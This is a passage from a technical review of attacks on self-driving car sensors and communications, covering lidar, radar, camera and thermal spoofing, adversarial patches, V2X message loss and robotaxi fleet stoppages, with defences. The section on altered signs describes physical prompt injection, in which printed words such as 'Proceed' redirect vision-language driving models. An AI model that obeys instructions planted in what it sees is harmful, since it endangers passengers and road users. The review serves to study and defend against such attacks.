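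A thermal camera helped in both kinds of test. It showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on warmer asphalt, and no heat difference where the lidar reported a phantom car. But a real parked car can cool to nearly the same temperature as the road, so a missing heat signature does not prove that a car is a phantom. Thermal cameras also have low resolution and may not detect a small or distant mirror.

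Yahia and colleagues also suggest checking the lidar's readings against those from ordinary cameras or radar. If only the lidar detects a car, or if it shows a clear road where a camera shows a cone, the software can flag the conflict. Cameras also pick up reflections, however, so the software may have to recognise the mirror in the camera image.

### False walls that shift the car's position

Lidar spoofing can affect the car's estimate of its own position as well as the objects it detects. If false points form a wall, the software that matches lidar scans with a map or earlier scans may calculate that the car has moved relative to it. The car could then steer out of its lane even if it still detects every other vehicle correctly.

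Earlier attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive shapes, because in a street with many buildings, thousands of correct matches outweigh the false ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) moved the false points so that the resulting errors pushed the position estimate consistently in one direction.

The researchers simulated attacks on three localisation programs at 100 places along each of three recorded routes. They counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. A stationary false wall succeeded in 22.8% of attempts on average, compared with 87.2% for the moving points. The 3-metre threshold is strict, because according to earlier work cited in the paper, an error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road or 0.74 metres on a highway could take a car out of its lane.

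In an indoor physical test, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time, but each success rate came from running the software 100 times on recorded data, not from 100 separate laser attacks. The test used the old VLP-16 lidar because the attack requires a predictable scan. The attacker must also know the car's route and lidar model. Nagata and colleagues expect random timing or coded pulses to make the attack less effective.

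The programs in these tests built their maps as they moved, so false walls could become part of the map. Many robotaxis use a stored map, which an attacker cannot alter by firing a laser at the car. False points could still cause errors when the car matches its lidar readings to that map, but the reported success rates may not apply to these robotaxis.

One defence against lidar spoofing compares the movement calculated from the lidar with that measured by inertial and wheel sensors. If the two disagree too much, the software discards the lidar position and relies on the other sensors until the attack ends. In simulations, 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the spoofing errors. But alarm settings are hard to choose for an unfamiliar route, and a slow false shift in the lidar position could look like normal drift in the inertial sensors, as with GNSS spoofing.

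The backup position also stays accurate for only a short time. At the 2.4% drift that Nemec and colleagues measured with cheap sensors, the error would reach 0.29 metres after 12 metres of driving, which takes less than a second at 50 km/h. Better inertial sensors would keep the position accurate for longer, but a car should also use cameras to follow the lane markings while it slows down.

### Spoofed radar and ultrasonic echoes

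A radar spoofer receives a car's signal and sends back an altered copy. Radar measures speed as well as distance, so a convincing false object must have a speed that matches its change in distance. If it appears to approach at 10 metres per second, its distance must shrink by 10 metres each second. A car that tracks objects over time can reject a false object whose distance doesn't change at the measured speed.

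Radar also measures the direction a signal comes from, so Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* that the spoofer must be in the same lane as the target to create a convincing false vehicle ahead. A signal from another lane arrives at a wider angle, which can reveal the attack. In practice, this restricts attackers more than with lidar, which Sato and colleagues attacked from the roadside.

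Li and colleagues review an experiment in which Komissarov and Wool used one radar to forge both distance and speed, causing an emergency stop and sudden acceleration. Yan and colleagues made the radar of a Tesla Model S detect a vehicle that wasn't there and disrupted its measurement of the distance to the car ahead. In another experiment, researchers attacked a Lincoln's radar from the roadside and fed the false detections into Apollo. That test suggests the same-lane rule has exceptions, although the car was not driving itself in response to the detections.

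Changing a radar's chirps unpredictably makes it harder for an attacker to forge an echo in advance, but the attacker can still copy a chirp and return it later. As with lidar, the delayed copy normally appears farther away than the spoofer. Comparing the radar's detections with those of a camera or lidar can expose the false object if the other sensor has a clear view.

Ultrasonic sensors are easier to deceive because sound is much slower than light. A timing error of one millisecond moves a false echo by only about 17 centimetres, so an attacker does not need nanosecond timing. Li and colleagues describe experiments with false echoes and ultrasonic noise, including tests on a Tesla Model S. Other researchers covered an obstacle with acoustic foam, which absorbs the sound and can prevent an echo.

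A false echo could make a parking car stop for no reason, while noise or foam could hide a real obstacle and let the car hit it. Ultrasonic sensors have a range of only a few metres, so these attacks matter mostly during parking and other slow manoeuvres. Some cars also use the sensors to monitor blind spots, where missing a vehicle could make a lane change dangerous. Cameras or short-range radar can provide a second check, and at parking speed the car usually has time to stop if the readings differ.

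## Attacks on cameras with light, patterns and signs

A camera transmits no signal of its own, so it cannot reject an attacker's light the way a lidar can reject pulses that lack the right code. An attacker can shine light into the lens or change the scene, for example with a sticker, a projected pattern or a printed sign. When the attacker changes the scene, the camera still records it accurately, but the software misinterprets the image.

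### Blinding and pulsed light

A strong light aimed at a camera saturates its pixels, much as low sun does, and hides whatever lies near the light in the image. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the lens and has to keep the light on it while the car moves. Software can recognise a mostly white image as faulty fairly easily, so a car that checks its camera images should at least slow down.

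Many cameras record an image row by row, so rapidly flickering light leaves bright and dark stripes across the image. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an attack called GhostStripe, which used flicker that people could not see to create these stripes and make software misread traffic signs.

Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, studied high dynamic range (HDR) cameras, which combine long and short exposures. The method assumes that the lighting stays the same between exposures. In one sensor design they cite, the long exposure lasts 43 milliseconds and the short one 0.043 milliseconds, so a brief flash will usually fall within the long exposure and miss the short one. The two exposures then record different brightness levels for the same scene, so the combined image can be too dark, too bright or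 low in contrast. Ordinary LED lamps can accidentally cause a similar problem.

Indoor tests on seven cameras compared the pulses with steady light and irregular flashing. On a home security camera, steady light raised the median image brightness from 11 to 68, but pulsed light lowered it to 9, slightly darker than with no added light. About a third of the images were at least 80% darker than under steady light, as were half of the images from an iPhone. Most of the other cameras produced brighter images or lost contrast only in places. A camera without HDR also produced some much darker images, so the mixing of exposures may not explain the whole effect.

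The only test on a vehicle used a parked car running openpilot, a driver-assistance program, with the light 3 metres in front of the camera. In 23% of the images, the area showing a traffic cone became at least 50% darker. The area showing a pedestrian became brighter. The program's display stopped showing a planned path, but Domeke and colleagues did not examine whether the software still detected the objects, and they do not claim that it would have driven dangerously.

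The attack also needs darkness and a short distance. In a simulation with the light 4 metres away, the strongest setting darkened the image by 80% at night but changed it by only 3.5% in daylight. The effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in 0.7 seconds. A roadside light would therefore affect the camera only briefly, though one on the vehicle ahead could stay in range longer.

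As a defence, the camera can discard any exposure whose brightness does not fit the others. In simulated night scenes with one corrupted exposure out of three, this method found the bad exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no good ones. The median brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. The tests corrupted only the long exposure, so the result does not cover light that reaches several exposures. The unoptimised program added 109 milliseconds per image, which is longer than the interval between driving decisions in Mobileye's system. Cameras that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment should largely avoid the problem.

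### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Zoox, Nuro and some other developers have added thermal cameras, which form images from the heat that objects give off and so work in complete darkness. *The Heat is On*, which Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, reports three weaknesses in how these cameras produce images.

A hot object can reduce the contrast in a thermal camera's image. The sensor distinguishes thousands of heat levels, which the software must compress into 256 levels of brightness. If a scene ranges from 20 to 40 °C and the software divides that range evenly, a pedestrian 5 °C warmer than the background stands out by 64 levels. If a vehicle's exhaust at 220 °C enters the scene, the range becomes ten times wider and the pedestrian stands out by only about 6 levels. Cameras use uneven scales to prevent this, but researchers found that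 a hot object can make those scales behave almost like an even one.

Calibration is another weakness. The pixels drift, so the camera updates a correction for each one every few minutes, on the assumption that a moving car's view keeps changing. If a hot object stays in the same part of the image, perhaps while the car waits at a traffic light, the correction includes some of its heat. The object's outline then remains in the image after the object has gone, and a detector may report it as a pedestrian. Reflections inside the lens can also create a false shape, but only while the heat source is present.

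In tests at 40 km/h with a heat source beside a standing pedestrian, three detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from one camera model and in 43% to 78% of the images from another. Outlines left by the calibration process led the detectors to report a false pedestrian in at least 92%, 84% and 55% of the images from three cameras. Bhupathiraju and colleagues analysed recorded images and did not test whether a car would brake. To create the outlines, they had to hold a small heat source within about 3 metres of the camera, though a larger one could work from further away.

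Adding an ordinary camera did not reliably prevent false detections. The researchers gave two detectors unaltered colour images together with thermal images that contained false reflections. In the worst conditions, the detectors reported a false pedestrian in 91% and 98% of cases. The researchers attribute the higher figure to a design that favours the thermal image because colour images are often poor at night. The same weighting problem arises with the camera and radar in fog.

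Three changes to the image processing worked well in tests. Leaving abnormally hot areas out of the contrast calculation reduced the loss in detection precision from 50% to 4%. Pausing the correction for any pixel whose value kept rising prevented the leftover outlines, and dimming the places where reflections would appear removed the false shapes. These measures would not stop an older kind of attack, in which a person wears hot or cold patches to change their outline. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) points out that the detector itself has to handle these patches, because the camera shows them accurately.

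### Patterns that mislead a detector

Detection software learns from examples which shapes and colours indicate a pedestrian or a stop sign. It can also respond strongly to patterns that mean nothing to a person. An attacker can use a computer to search for a pattern that hides an object, and print it as a sticker, known as an adversarial patch. Let $p(\delta, t)$ be the detector's confidence that the object is present when pattern $\delta$ covers part of it, under viewing conditions $t$ such as distance, angle and lighting. The search looks for

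$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_t\big[\,p(\delta, t)\,\big],$$

the pattern with the lowest average confidence over many conditions. Without the average, the search might find a pattern that works from one position and fails as soon as the car moves.

Gupta and Passerone trace how these attacks developed. In 2018, ShapeShifter used this kind of averaging to produce stop signs that a detector consistently misclassified as other objects. Later patterns printed on a car's bonnet hid the car from a detector, and others disguised as dirt on the road made lane-keeping software steer left. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the pattern over a vehicle's whole surface so that it works from more angles.

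In most of these studies, the attackers could examine the detector, or one very like it, while designing the pattern. A carmaker's software is usually secret, so an attacker has to design the pattern on a public detector and hope that it also works on the car's.

### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera measures distance by comparing images from two lenses a short distance apart. A nearby object shifts more between the images than a distant one. The standard formula, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses to turn these shifts into a depth map, is

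$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $Z$ is the distance, $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the spacing between the lenses, and $d$ is the shift in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000 pixels and $B$ is 12 centimetres, an object 20 metres away shifts by 6 pixels.

To find the shift, the software has to match each point in one image with the same point in the other. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that repeating patterns make this ambiguous because several places look identical. If the software in the example matches a stripe with its neighbour 3 pixels away, the shift becomes 9 or 3 pixels, and the measured distance becomes 13 or 40 metres. Differentiating the formula shows that a small error of $\Delta d$ in the shift changes the measured distance by about $Z^2\,\Delta d/(fB)$, so the distance error grows with the square of the distance.

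*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can control this error with simple repeating patterns. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away, which could delay braking, or up to 12 metres closer, which could cause unnecessary braking. The same weakness affected two conventional matching programs, three neural networks and a system that combined stereo images with lidar. The researchers trace the weakness to how the cameras sample and calibrate images, and existing defences did not stop the attack.

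Researchers attacked a widely used driving framework by projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In a test with a real vehicle, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking. The results for speeds up to 40 km/h come from a simulator. A car at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres in half a second, so this attack needs far less time than one that has to hide an object during the car's whole approach. The attacker also needs no knowledge of the car's neural networks.

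A striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker, so this is a safety problem as well as a security one. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a test in which a scratched cover over one lens of a stereo camera created a false surface much closer than the real one, even though the other lens was clean. In a related test of depth estimated from a single camera at night, software for removing flare reduced an error of 23% to about 20% at best.

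As a remedy, *Illusion of Depth* proposes checking how similar the candidate matches are. If several fit almost equally well, the software can suppress the result instead of picking one. The car then has no distance for that part of the image and must get it from another sensor or slow down.

### Altered signs and written instructions

Attackers can change the rules a car follows by making it misread signs or detect false ones. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a mirror made software read a 30 km/h speed limit as 80 km/h. In another, reflective patches that looked harmless by day caused errors at night when headlights lit them. Attackers have also shown false signs and pedestrians on electronic displays.

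An attack's success often depends on the type of sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a method that relied on what an image generator had already learned about signs succeeded in 82.2% of attempts with stop signs, but in 14.6% with a Chinese speed-limit sign that the generator had not learned.

Driving systems built on vision-language models have a different weakness, because these models can treat words in the scene as instructions. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested signs meant to change a vehicle's decision. The signs succeeded 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a research driving system, and, in the best results, more than 87% of the time against a small robotic vehicle.

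DriveLM correctly stopped for pedestrians despite signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed", but it decided to drive on when the researchers changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign. That version of DriveLM used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the attack's success rate may not hold for newer models. But a person would not give the sign more authority because of its colours, and the changed decision suggests that correct behaviour on a few test signs is poor evidence of safety.

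Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, assumed an attacker who did not know what question the system would give the model. They tested printed text on ten models and reported success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation and over 80% on a small ground vehicle. The tasks included navigation and answering questions about a scene, so these are not rates for road driving. In a benchmark cited in *Not What You Asked For* (2026), misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 models.

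Ling and colleagues say that such models are too slow for safety-critical control and mostly help to describe or interpret the scene. A misleading sign can do less harm if a separate program controls the brakes and checks for pedestrians. Systems such as Alpamayo R1 have less of that separation because the same model interprets the images and plans the car's path.

### How published attacks fared on commercial cars

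Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether patterns from three published attacks could hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from cars on sale to the public. They used four car models from 2023 and 2024 and did not identify which results belonged to which manufacturer. Their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, was presented at NDSS in 2025.

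The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar detectors. The two successful patterns both hid a stop sign from the same car model, and each worked in all three runs. That model still recognised every altered speed-limit sign.

Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, because a pattern that worked half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. Failure in 28 combinations is much stronger evidence that the published rates did not hold for these cars.

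Part of the explanation may be that the cars stored the signs they detected. The researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. Because these cars store a sign after a single detection, a fake sign has to work only once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to work for the whole approach.

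Suppose the approach contains $m$ periods, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and an attack works in period $i$ with probability $f_i$. If the periods are independent, the chances of success are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} f_i, \qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-f_i).$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five periods, it keeps a real sign hidden through all five 3% of the time and makes a fake sign register at least once 97% of the time. The gap between these rates is probably smaller in practice because the periods are not fully independent: the same sticker in the same light tends to keep working or keep failing.

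Wang and colleagues used this model to reassess the three attacks, this time giving the attacker full knowledge of the detector:

| Attack on a stop sign | Average share of images in which the sign was hidden | Estimated chance of hiding it for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5% | 5.2% |

A high average success rate can hide large differences between distances. RP2 hid the sign in every image taken from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres, so a car driving towards the sign would almost certainly detect it before passing. Repeated views help the attacker when the sign is fake, because each one is another chance for the car to detect it. A fake stop sign from the SIB study had an estimated 87.6% chance of registering, and 64.2% on detectors the attacker had not studied.

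Storing signs cannot explain all the failures, however, because one of the four car models did not store stop signs and all six patterns still failed against it. The model that two patterns fooled did store them. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones must also have mattered, but the researchers could not inspect the commercial software.

The tests may also have made signs harder to hide than they would be at normal driving speeds. For safety, the cars drove at 5 mph (8 km/h) on a car park roof, which gave them about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away. At 50 km/h they would have had 3.6 seconds. If an attack had a 90% chance of working in each second, the formula gives a 9% chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach at 8 km/h and a 68% chance at 50 km/h. The cars were also driver-assistance models that displayed signs to a human, so the results do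 not directly apply to robotaxis.

### Checking the camera against other information

Lidar and radar can still detect an obstacle when light or a pattern has misled the camera. They help much less with lane markings, a sign's wording or the colour of a traffic light. Domeke and colleagues warn that a car may keep relying on a corrupted image if the camera reports no fault.

A stored map can show where a stop sign should be, so an attacker gains less by hiding one. Maps are less reliable against fake signs, because a car that ignored every sign missing from its map would also ignore temporary speed limits at road works. A cautiously designed car could obey an unexpected stop sign but check an unexpected rise in the speed limit before speeding up, though it would sometimes stop unnecessarily.

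Software can also look for signs of the attack itself. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, 2025) reports a detector for attacks that use light just beyond the visible range. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one figure, was up to 99%. Even with a score that high, most alarms on the road could be false because attacks are rare. The same problem affects warnings of poor visibility. The car could respond to an alarm by looking again or checking the map, but it could not brake hard each time.

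Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that vision-language models differ so much in their vulnerability to attacks using written text that no single defence suits them all. A manufacturer that replaces the model in its cars would therefore have to test its defences again, even if the cameras and the rest of the software stayed the same.

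## Lost and late messages from the roadside, other cars and remote staff

A radio message can carry information that the car's own sensors cannot collect, such as the position of a vehicle behind a building or the number of seconds until a traffic light changes. It can also fail to arrive, which is the case $\gamma_k = 0$ in the model of a single measurement. A missing message is often less dangerous than a wrong value, because the software can detect the loss. But driverless fleets have repeatedly blocked traffic when their cars could not reach remote staff or had to wait for an answer.

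### What the messages carry

In the United States, cars with V2X radios broadcast a "basic safety message" about ten times a second. It contains the sender's position, speed, heading, acceleration and size, and whether the brakes are on. European cars send a similar message one to ten times a second, more often when they are turning or changing speed. Any radio in range can receive these broadcasts. Receivers do not confirm them, so the sender gets no indication of which cars missed one.

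V2I messages can carry a traffic light's current state, the expected time of its next change and a small map of the lanes it controls. The expected time stays useful for a while after the link fails. If the last message gave at least six more seconds of green, the car can count on those six seconds, but after that it has to read the light with its cameras. In a power cut, the light and its radio fail together unless they have a battery.

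Most of these messages use frequencies around 5.9 GHz, where two technologies have competed, and a radio built for one cannot decode the other. The older one, called DSRC in the United States and ITS-G5 in Europe, is a form of Wi-Fi. The newer one, cellular V2X (C-V2X), comes from mobile phone technology but can send messages directly from car to car without a phone mast.

US regulators originally reserved 75 MHz of spectrum for road traffic. In 2020, the Federal Communications Commission opened the lower 45 MHz to Wi-Fi and kept 30 MHz for vehicles. In November 2024, it adopted final rules for C-V2X and gave operators about two years to shut down DSRC, so the switch is nearly complete. China also chose C-V2X. Europe does not prescribe a technology, and Volkswagen has fitted Wi-Fi-based radios to several models since about 2020.

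Few cars have either radio, which limits the benefit of V2V messages more than message loss does. If 10% of cars had compatible radios, both cars would have one in only 1% of encounters between two cars. A self-driving car therefore has to drive safely without V2V messages.

### How messages get lost

V2X radio signals weaken with distance and typically reach a few hundred metres on an open road, or less when buildings or lorries are in the way. Because the waves are only about 5 centimetres long, they bend little around corners, so the link is weakest at blind junctions, where a warning would be most useful.

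Two messages sent at the same time on the same frequencies can destroy each other. Wi-Fi-based radios reduce this risk by checking for other signals before they send, but two cars on opposite sides of a hill may fail to detect each other and transmit together. A car at the top then receives neither message. If each message lasts half a millisecond and each car sends ten a second, a sender that cannot detect another car will overlap with about 1% of that car's messages. With 50 such senders, the loss reaches 39%.

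C-V2X radios instead reserve a repeating time slot. If two cars choose the same slot, their messages keep colliding until one car chooses a new slot, typically after 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Neither car can detect the collisions by listening, because a radio cannot receive while it is sending. These collisions cause consecutive messages to be lost, which matters more for the receiving car than the average loss rate does.

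Heavy traffic makes both loss and delay worse. A car that sends ten messages a second, each lasting half a millisecond, uses 0.5% of the channel's time, so 200 cars in range would fill it. Radios send less often in dense traffic, which leaves every receiver with older information.

Interference from neighbouring bands is a particular concern in the United States because Wi-Fi now operates next to the V2X channel. A Wi-Fi device inside the car might be 1 metre from the antenna and another car 300 metres away. If both transmit at equal power, the Wi-Fi signal arrives 90,000 times stronger, so even a small leak into the V2X channel can drown out the other car's signal.

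A jammer deliberately causes messages to be lost or late. Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming*, tested a remedy on a small wheeled robot that received its commands by Wi-Fi. When software detected jamming, the robot switched to a second link that was already connected, and it regained contact in 141 milliseconds on average. Its path error was 78.9% lower than when it disconnected and joined another network, which can take seconds.

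A car at 30 metres per second travels 4.2 metres in 141 milliseconds, so a similar switch could be useful for cars that follow each other closely. But the result shows little about road traffic, because the robot drove around a one-metre square and was never more than a few metres from the jammer. Barajas and colleagues also note that a jammer able to follow the link to its second band could defeat the method.

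GNSS jamming can also disrupt V2X, because cars use satellite signals to work out the position they broadcast, and C-V2X radios use them to keep their time slots aligned.

### What an old message is worth

Messages can also be late. The radio transmission usually takes a few hundredths of a second at most, but a busy channel adds delay, and the position in a car's message may already be old when the car sends it. Each message carries the time of its measurements, so the receiver can calculate where the other car should be now.

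Suppose the other car was travelling at 30 metres per second when it sent its last message, and could have braked at 5 metres per second squared from that moment. The table compares software that treats the last reported position as current with software that assumes the car has kept moving at its last known speed.

| Age of the message | Error if treated as current, at constant speed | Error after moving it forward, if the car braked |
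|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 0.03 m |
| 0.3 s | 9 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 s | 30 m | 2.5 m |
| 2 s | 60 m | 10 m |

A late message with a correct timestamp is therefore still useful for several tenths of a second. After a second or two, the other car may have braked or turned, and the receiving car cannot work that out from the old message.

A Kalman filter tracks this growing uncertainty. When no reading arrives, it makes its prediction as usual and skips the update, so the variance $P$ grows by $Q$ at each step. In the gap example, the standard deviation is 0.21 metres with regular readings, 0.38 metres after one second without a reading, and 0.74 metres after five. A planner that keeps a margin of three standard deviations would widen it from 0.64 to 1.14 and then 2.2 metres.

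### How many messages an estimator needs

In the gap example, an old error stays the same size until the next reading, but in an unstable process the error grows by itself. When a lorry reverses with a trailer, for instance, a small angle between the lorry and the trailer grows faster and faster unless the driver corrects it.

In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues calculated how many readings an estimator needs in such a case. Suppose the error grows by a factor $a$ at each step, and each reading arrives with probability $\lambda$, independently of the others. The expected variance of the error stays bounded only if

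$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

The one-dimensional case has a short derivation. Let $V_k$ be the variance just before reading $k$. If the reading is lost, the variance becomes $a^2V_k + Q$. If it arrives, the filter's error is no worse than that of the reading itself, so the next variance is at most $a^2R + Q$. Averaging the two cases gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}] \le (1-\lambda)\,a^2\,\mathbb{E}[V_k] + \lambda a^2 R + Q.$$

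This stays bounded if $(1-\lambda)a^2$ is less than 1, which rearranges to the condition above. If $(1-\lambda)a^2$ is 1 or more, the lost readings alone make the average grow without limit.

If an error grows by 20% per step, $a = 1.2$ and the critical arrival rate is $1 - 1/1.44 = 0.31$. With the noise values from the gap example, the formula limits the typical error (the square root of the average variance) to at most 0.62 metres when 90% of readings arrive, 0.82 metres at 50% and 1.46 metres at 35%. If only 20% arrive, the average variance eventually grows by about 15% per step. The estimate may still be good most of the time, but occasional long gaps produce errors large enough to dominate the average.

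For the gap between two cars, $a$ is 1 and the critical rate is zero, so any positive arrival rate keeps the average bounded, though not necessarily small enough to drive safely. The result also assumes independent losses. A link that repeatedly worked for 45 seconds and then failed for 5 would deliver 90% of its messages, but with ten readings a second and $a = 1.2$, an error would grow about 9,000-fold during each failure.

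### Crossing a junction when messages are missing

Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou (2017), in *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, designed a method by which two self-driving cars could cross a junction without traffic lights, even if an unknown number of messages failed to arrive. It works as follows:

1. Each car regularly broadcasts its position, speed and acceleration.
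2. Before the point where it could no longer stop in time, each car sends its route and expected arrival time, and repeats them until it knows that the other car has received them.
3. Both cars then apply the same rule. If their paths conflict, the one due to arrive first keeps going and the other slows slightly.
4. If a car lacks either the other's plan or confirmation that its own plan arrived, it brakes so that it can stop before the area where the paths cross.
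5. The first car announces when it has left the junction, and the second can then speed up.

Suppose one car is 60 metres from the junction, travelling at 15 metres per second, and another is 50 metres away, travelling at 10. They would arrive after 4 and 5 seconds, so the first has priority. To be 5 metres short of the junction after 5 seconds, the second car needs to brake at only 0.4 metres per second squared. If messages are missing, the rule has it brake at 2 metres per second squared instead. It would then stop after 25 metres, leaving another 25 metres before the junction.

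The method is safe because a car needs a successful exchange before it may continue. Savic and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system in which cars could proceed unless a controller at the junction sent an order to override them. If that order was lost, the cars could collide.

In calculations based on a real data set, the crossing time increased only slightly even when several messages in a row were lost. The method assumes that each car receives at least one of the other's regular broadcasts. Otherwise, the cars have to detect each other with cameras or radar. It also assumes that no car sends false messages.

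### Following closely by radio

Adaptive cruise control uses radar to keep a set time gap to the car ahead. The following car can react only after the gap or the speed difference has changed. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, the car ahead also broadcasts its acceleration command by radio, so the following car can start braking at almost the same moment.

The delay matters most in a line of cars. The line has string stability if a change in speed does not grow as it passes from one car to the next. If each car amplified a change by 10%, a brief slowdown of 1 metre per second at the front would become 2.6 metres per second at the tenth car back and 6.7 at the twentieth. Cars at the back might have to stop even though the leader barely slowed.

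Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues calculated the shortest string-stable time gap in *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015). Without a link, slow fluctuations set the limit. For a fluctuation with angular frequency $\omega$, the ratio of the follower's squared amplitude to the leader's is approximately

$$\frac{1 + 2\omega^2/k_p}{1 + h^2\omega^2},$$

where $h$ is the time gap and $k_p$ is how strongly the follower reacts to an error in the gap. The ratio is at most 1 when $h \ge \sqrt{2/k_p}$. In their design, the car accelerates by 0.2 metres per second squared for each metre of error, so the time gap must be at least $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$ seconds.

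They also tested an intermediate method for when the link fails. The follower estimates the acceleration of the car ahead from its own radar and uses the estimate in place of the missing message. The table below gives the gaps at 30 metres per second, excluding the few metres the cars keep even when stationary. The second row applies the same model to a slower link.

| State of the link | Shortest string-stable time gap | Distance at 30 m/s |
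|---|---|---|
| Working, 0.02 s delay | 0.25 s | 7.5 m |
| Working, 0.15 s delay | about 0.7 s | 21 m |
| Lost, acceleration estimated from radar | 1.23 s | 37 m |
| Lost, ordinary adaptive cruise control | 3.16 s | 95 m |

The intermediate method recovers much of the benefit, but it has to estimate acceleration from noisy measurements of distance and speed, so the car reacts more slowly than it would with a working link. Ploeg and colleagues also worked out when messages are arriving so late that a car should switch to this method, even though the link has not failed completely.

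After the software switches to the radar-based method, the car still needs time to open a safe gap. If it drops back at 2 metres per second, it takes about 15 seconds to widen the gap from 7.5 to 37 metres. During that time it is closer than the radar-based method allows, and the cars behind it have to slow too. If the whole line loses its link at once, perhaps because of a jammer, every car has to widen its gap at the same time.

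A gap that is safe for two cars can still make a long line of them string unstable. George Gunter and colleagues tested seven cars with commercial adaptive cruise control and found that none was string stable. In practice, drivers set gaps of one to two seconds, and the main harm from instability is waves of braking in dense traffic.

### Driverless fleets and remote staff

Driverless cars also exchange messages with remote staff over the mobile network. When a Waymo car sends a query about an unusual situation, staff reply while the car's own software continues to control the steering and brakes. Remote driving, which Tesla uses when Cybercabs get stuck, depends much more on the link. If the video and the returning command together take half a second, a car at 30 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time, and farther while the remote driver reacts.

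Fleets have stalled in large numbers for different reasons:

| Event | Mobile network or link to the company | Dark traffic lights | Too many requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, August 2023 | Main cause, according to Cruise | No | Not reported |
| Prank on Waymo, San Francisco, 2025 | No | No | Dozens of ride orders for one street |
| Waymo, San Francisco, December 2025 | Delayed some answers | Prompted the cars' requests | Main cause of the long waits |
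| Baidu Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026 | Probable cause, not confirmed | No | Not reported as the cause |
| Waymo, San Francisco, July 2026 | Not reported | No | Heavy traffic and flat batteries instead |

In August 2023, about ten robotaxis operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said that crowds at a music festival elsewhere in the city had overloaded the mobile network, so its staff could not reroute the cars. If that explanation is right, the overloaded network and the design of the cars both caused the stoppage, because cars that lost contact with staff stayed in the road.

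### The Wuhan stoppage

A much larger failure of this kind probably happened in Wuhan on the evening of March 31, 2026. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped and could not move, according to a traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some stopped on elevated roads and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

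The police attributed the event to a "system failure", which could mean many things. An automated message in one car cited a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's publication that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. The timing supports this, since so many cars are unlikely to have developed separate faults on the same evening, but a bad software update could also affect many cars at once.

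凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days after the Wuhan stoppage, states that the cars lost contact with the cloud, the company's remote computers, and that this triggered a programmed stop on the spot. It does not identify its evidence. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not published the specific cause or its repairs. It is therefore unclear whether the mobile network or Baidu's own computers failed, and a car would detect much the same loss of contact in either case.

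Losing the link should not have left cars stopped in live lanes, because their cameras, lidar and onboard software presumably still worked. A car with those working could normally drive to the next safe place and park. Stopping on the spot makes sense if the sensors fail, but on an elevated road it exposes passengers to the traffic behind them.

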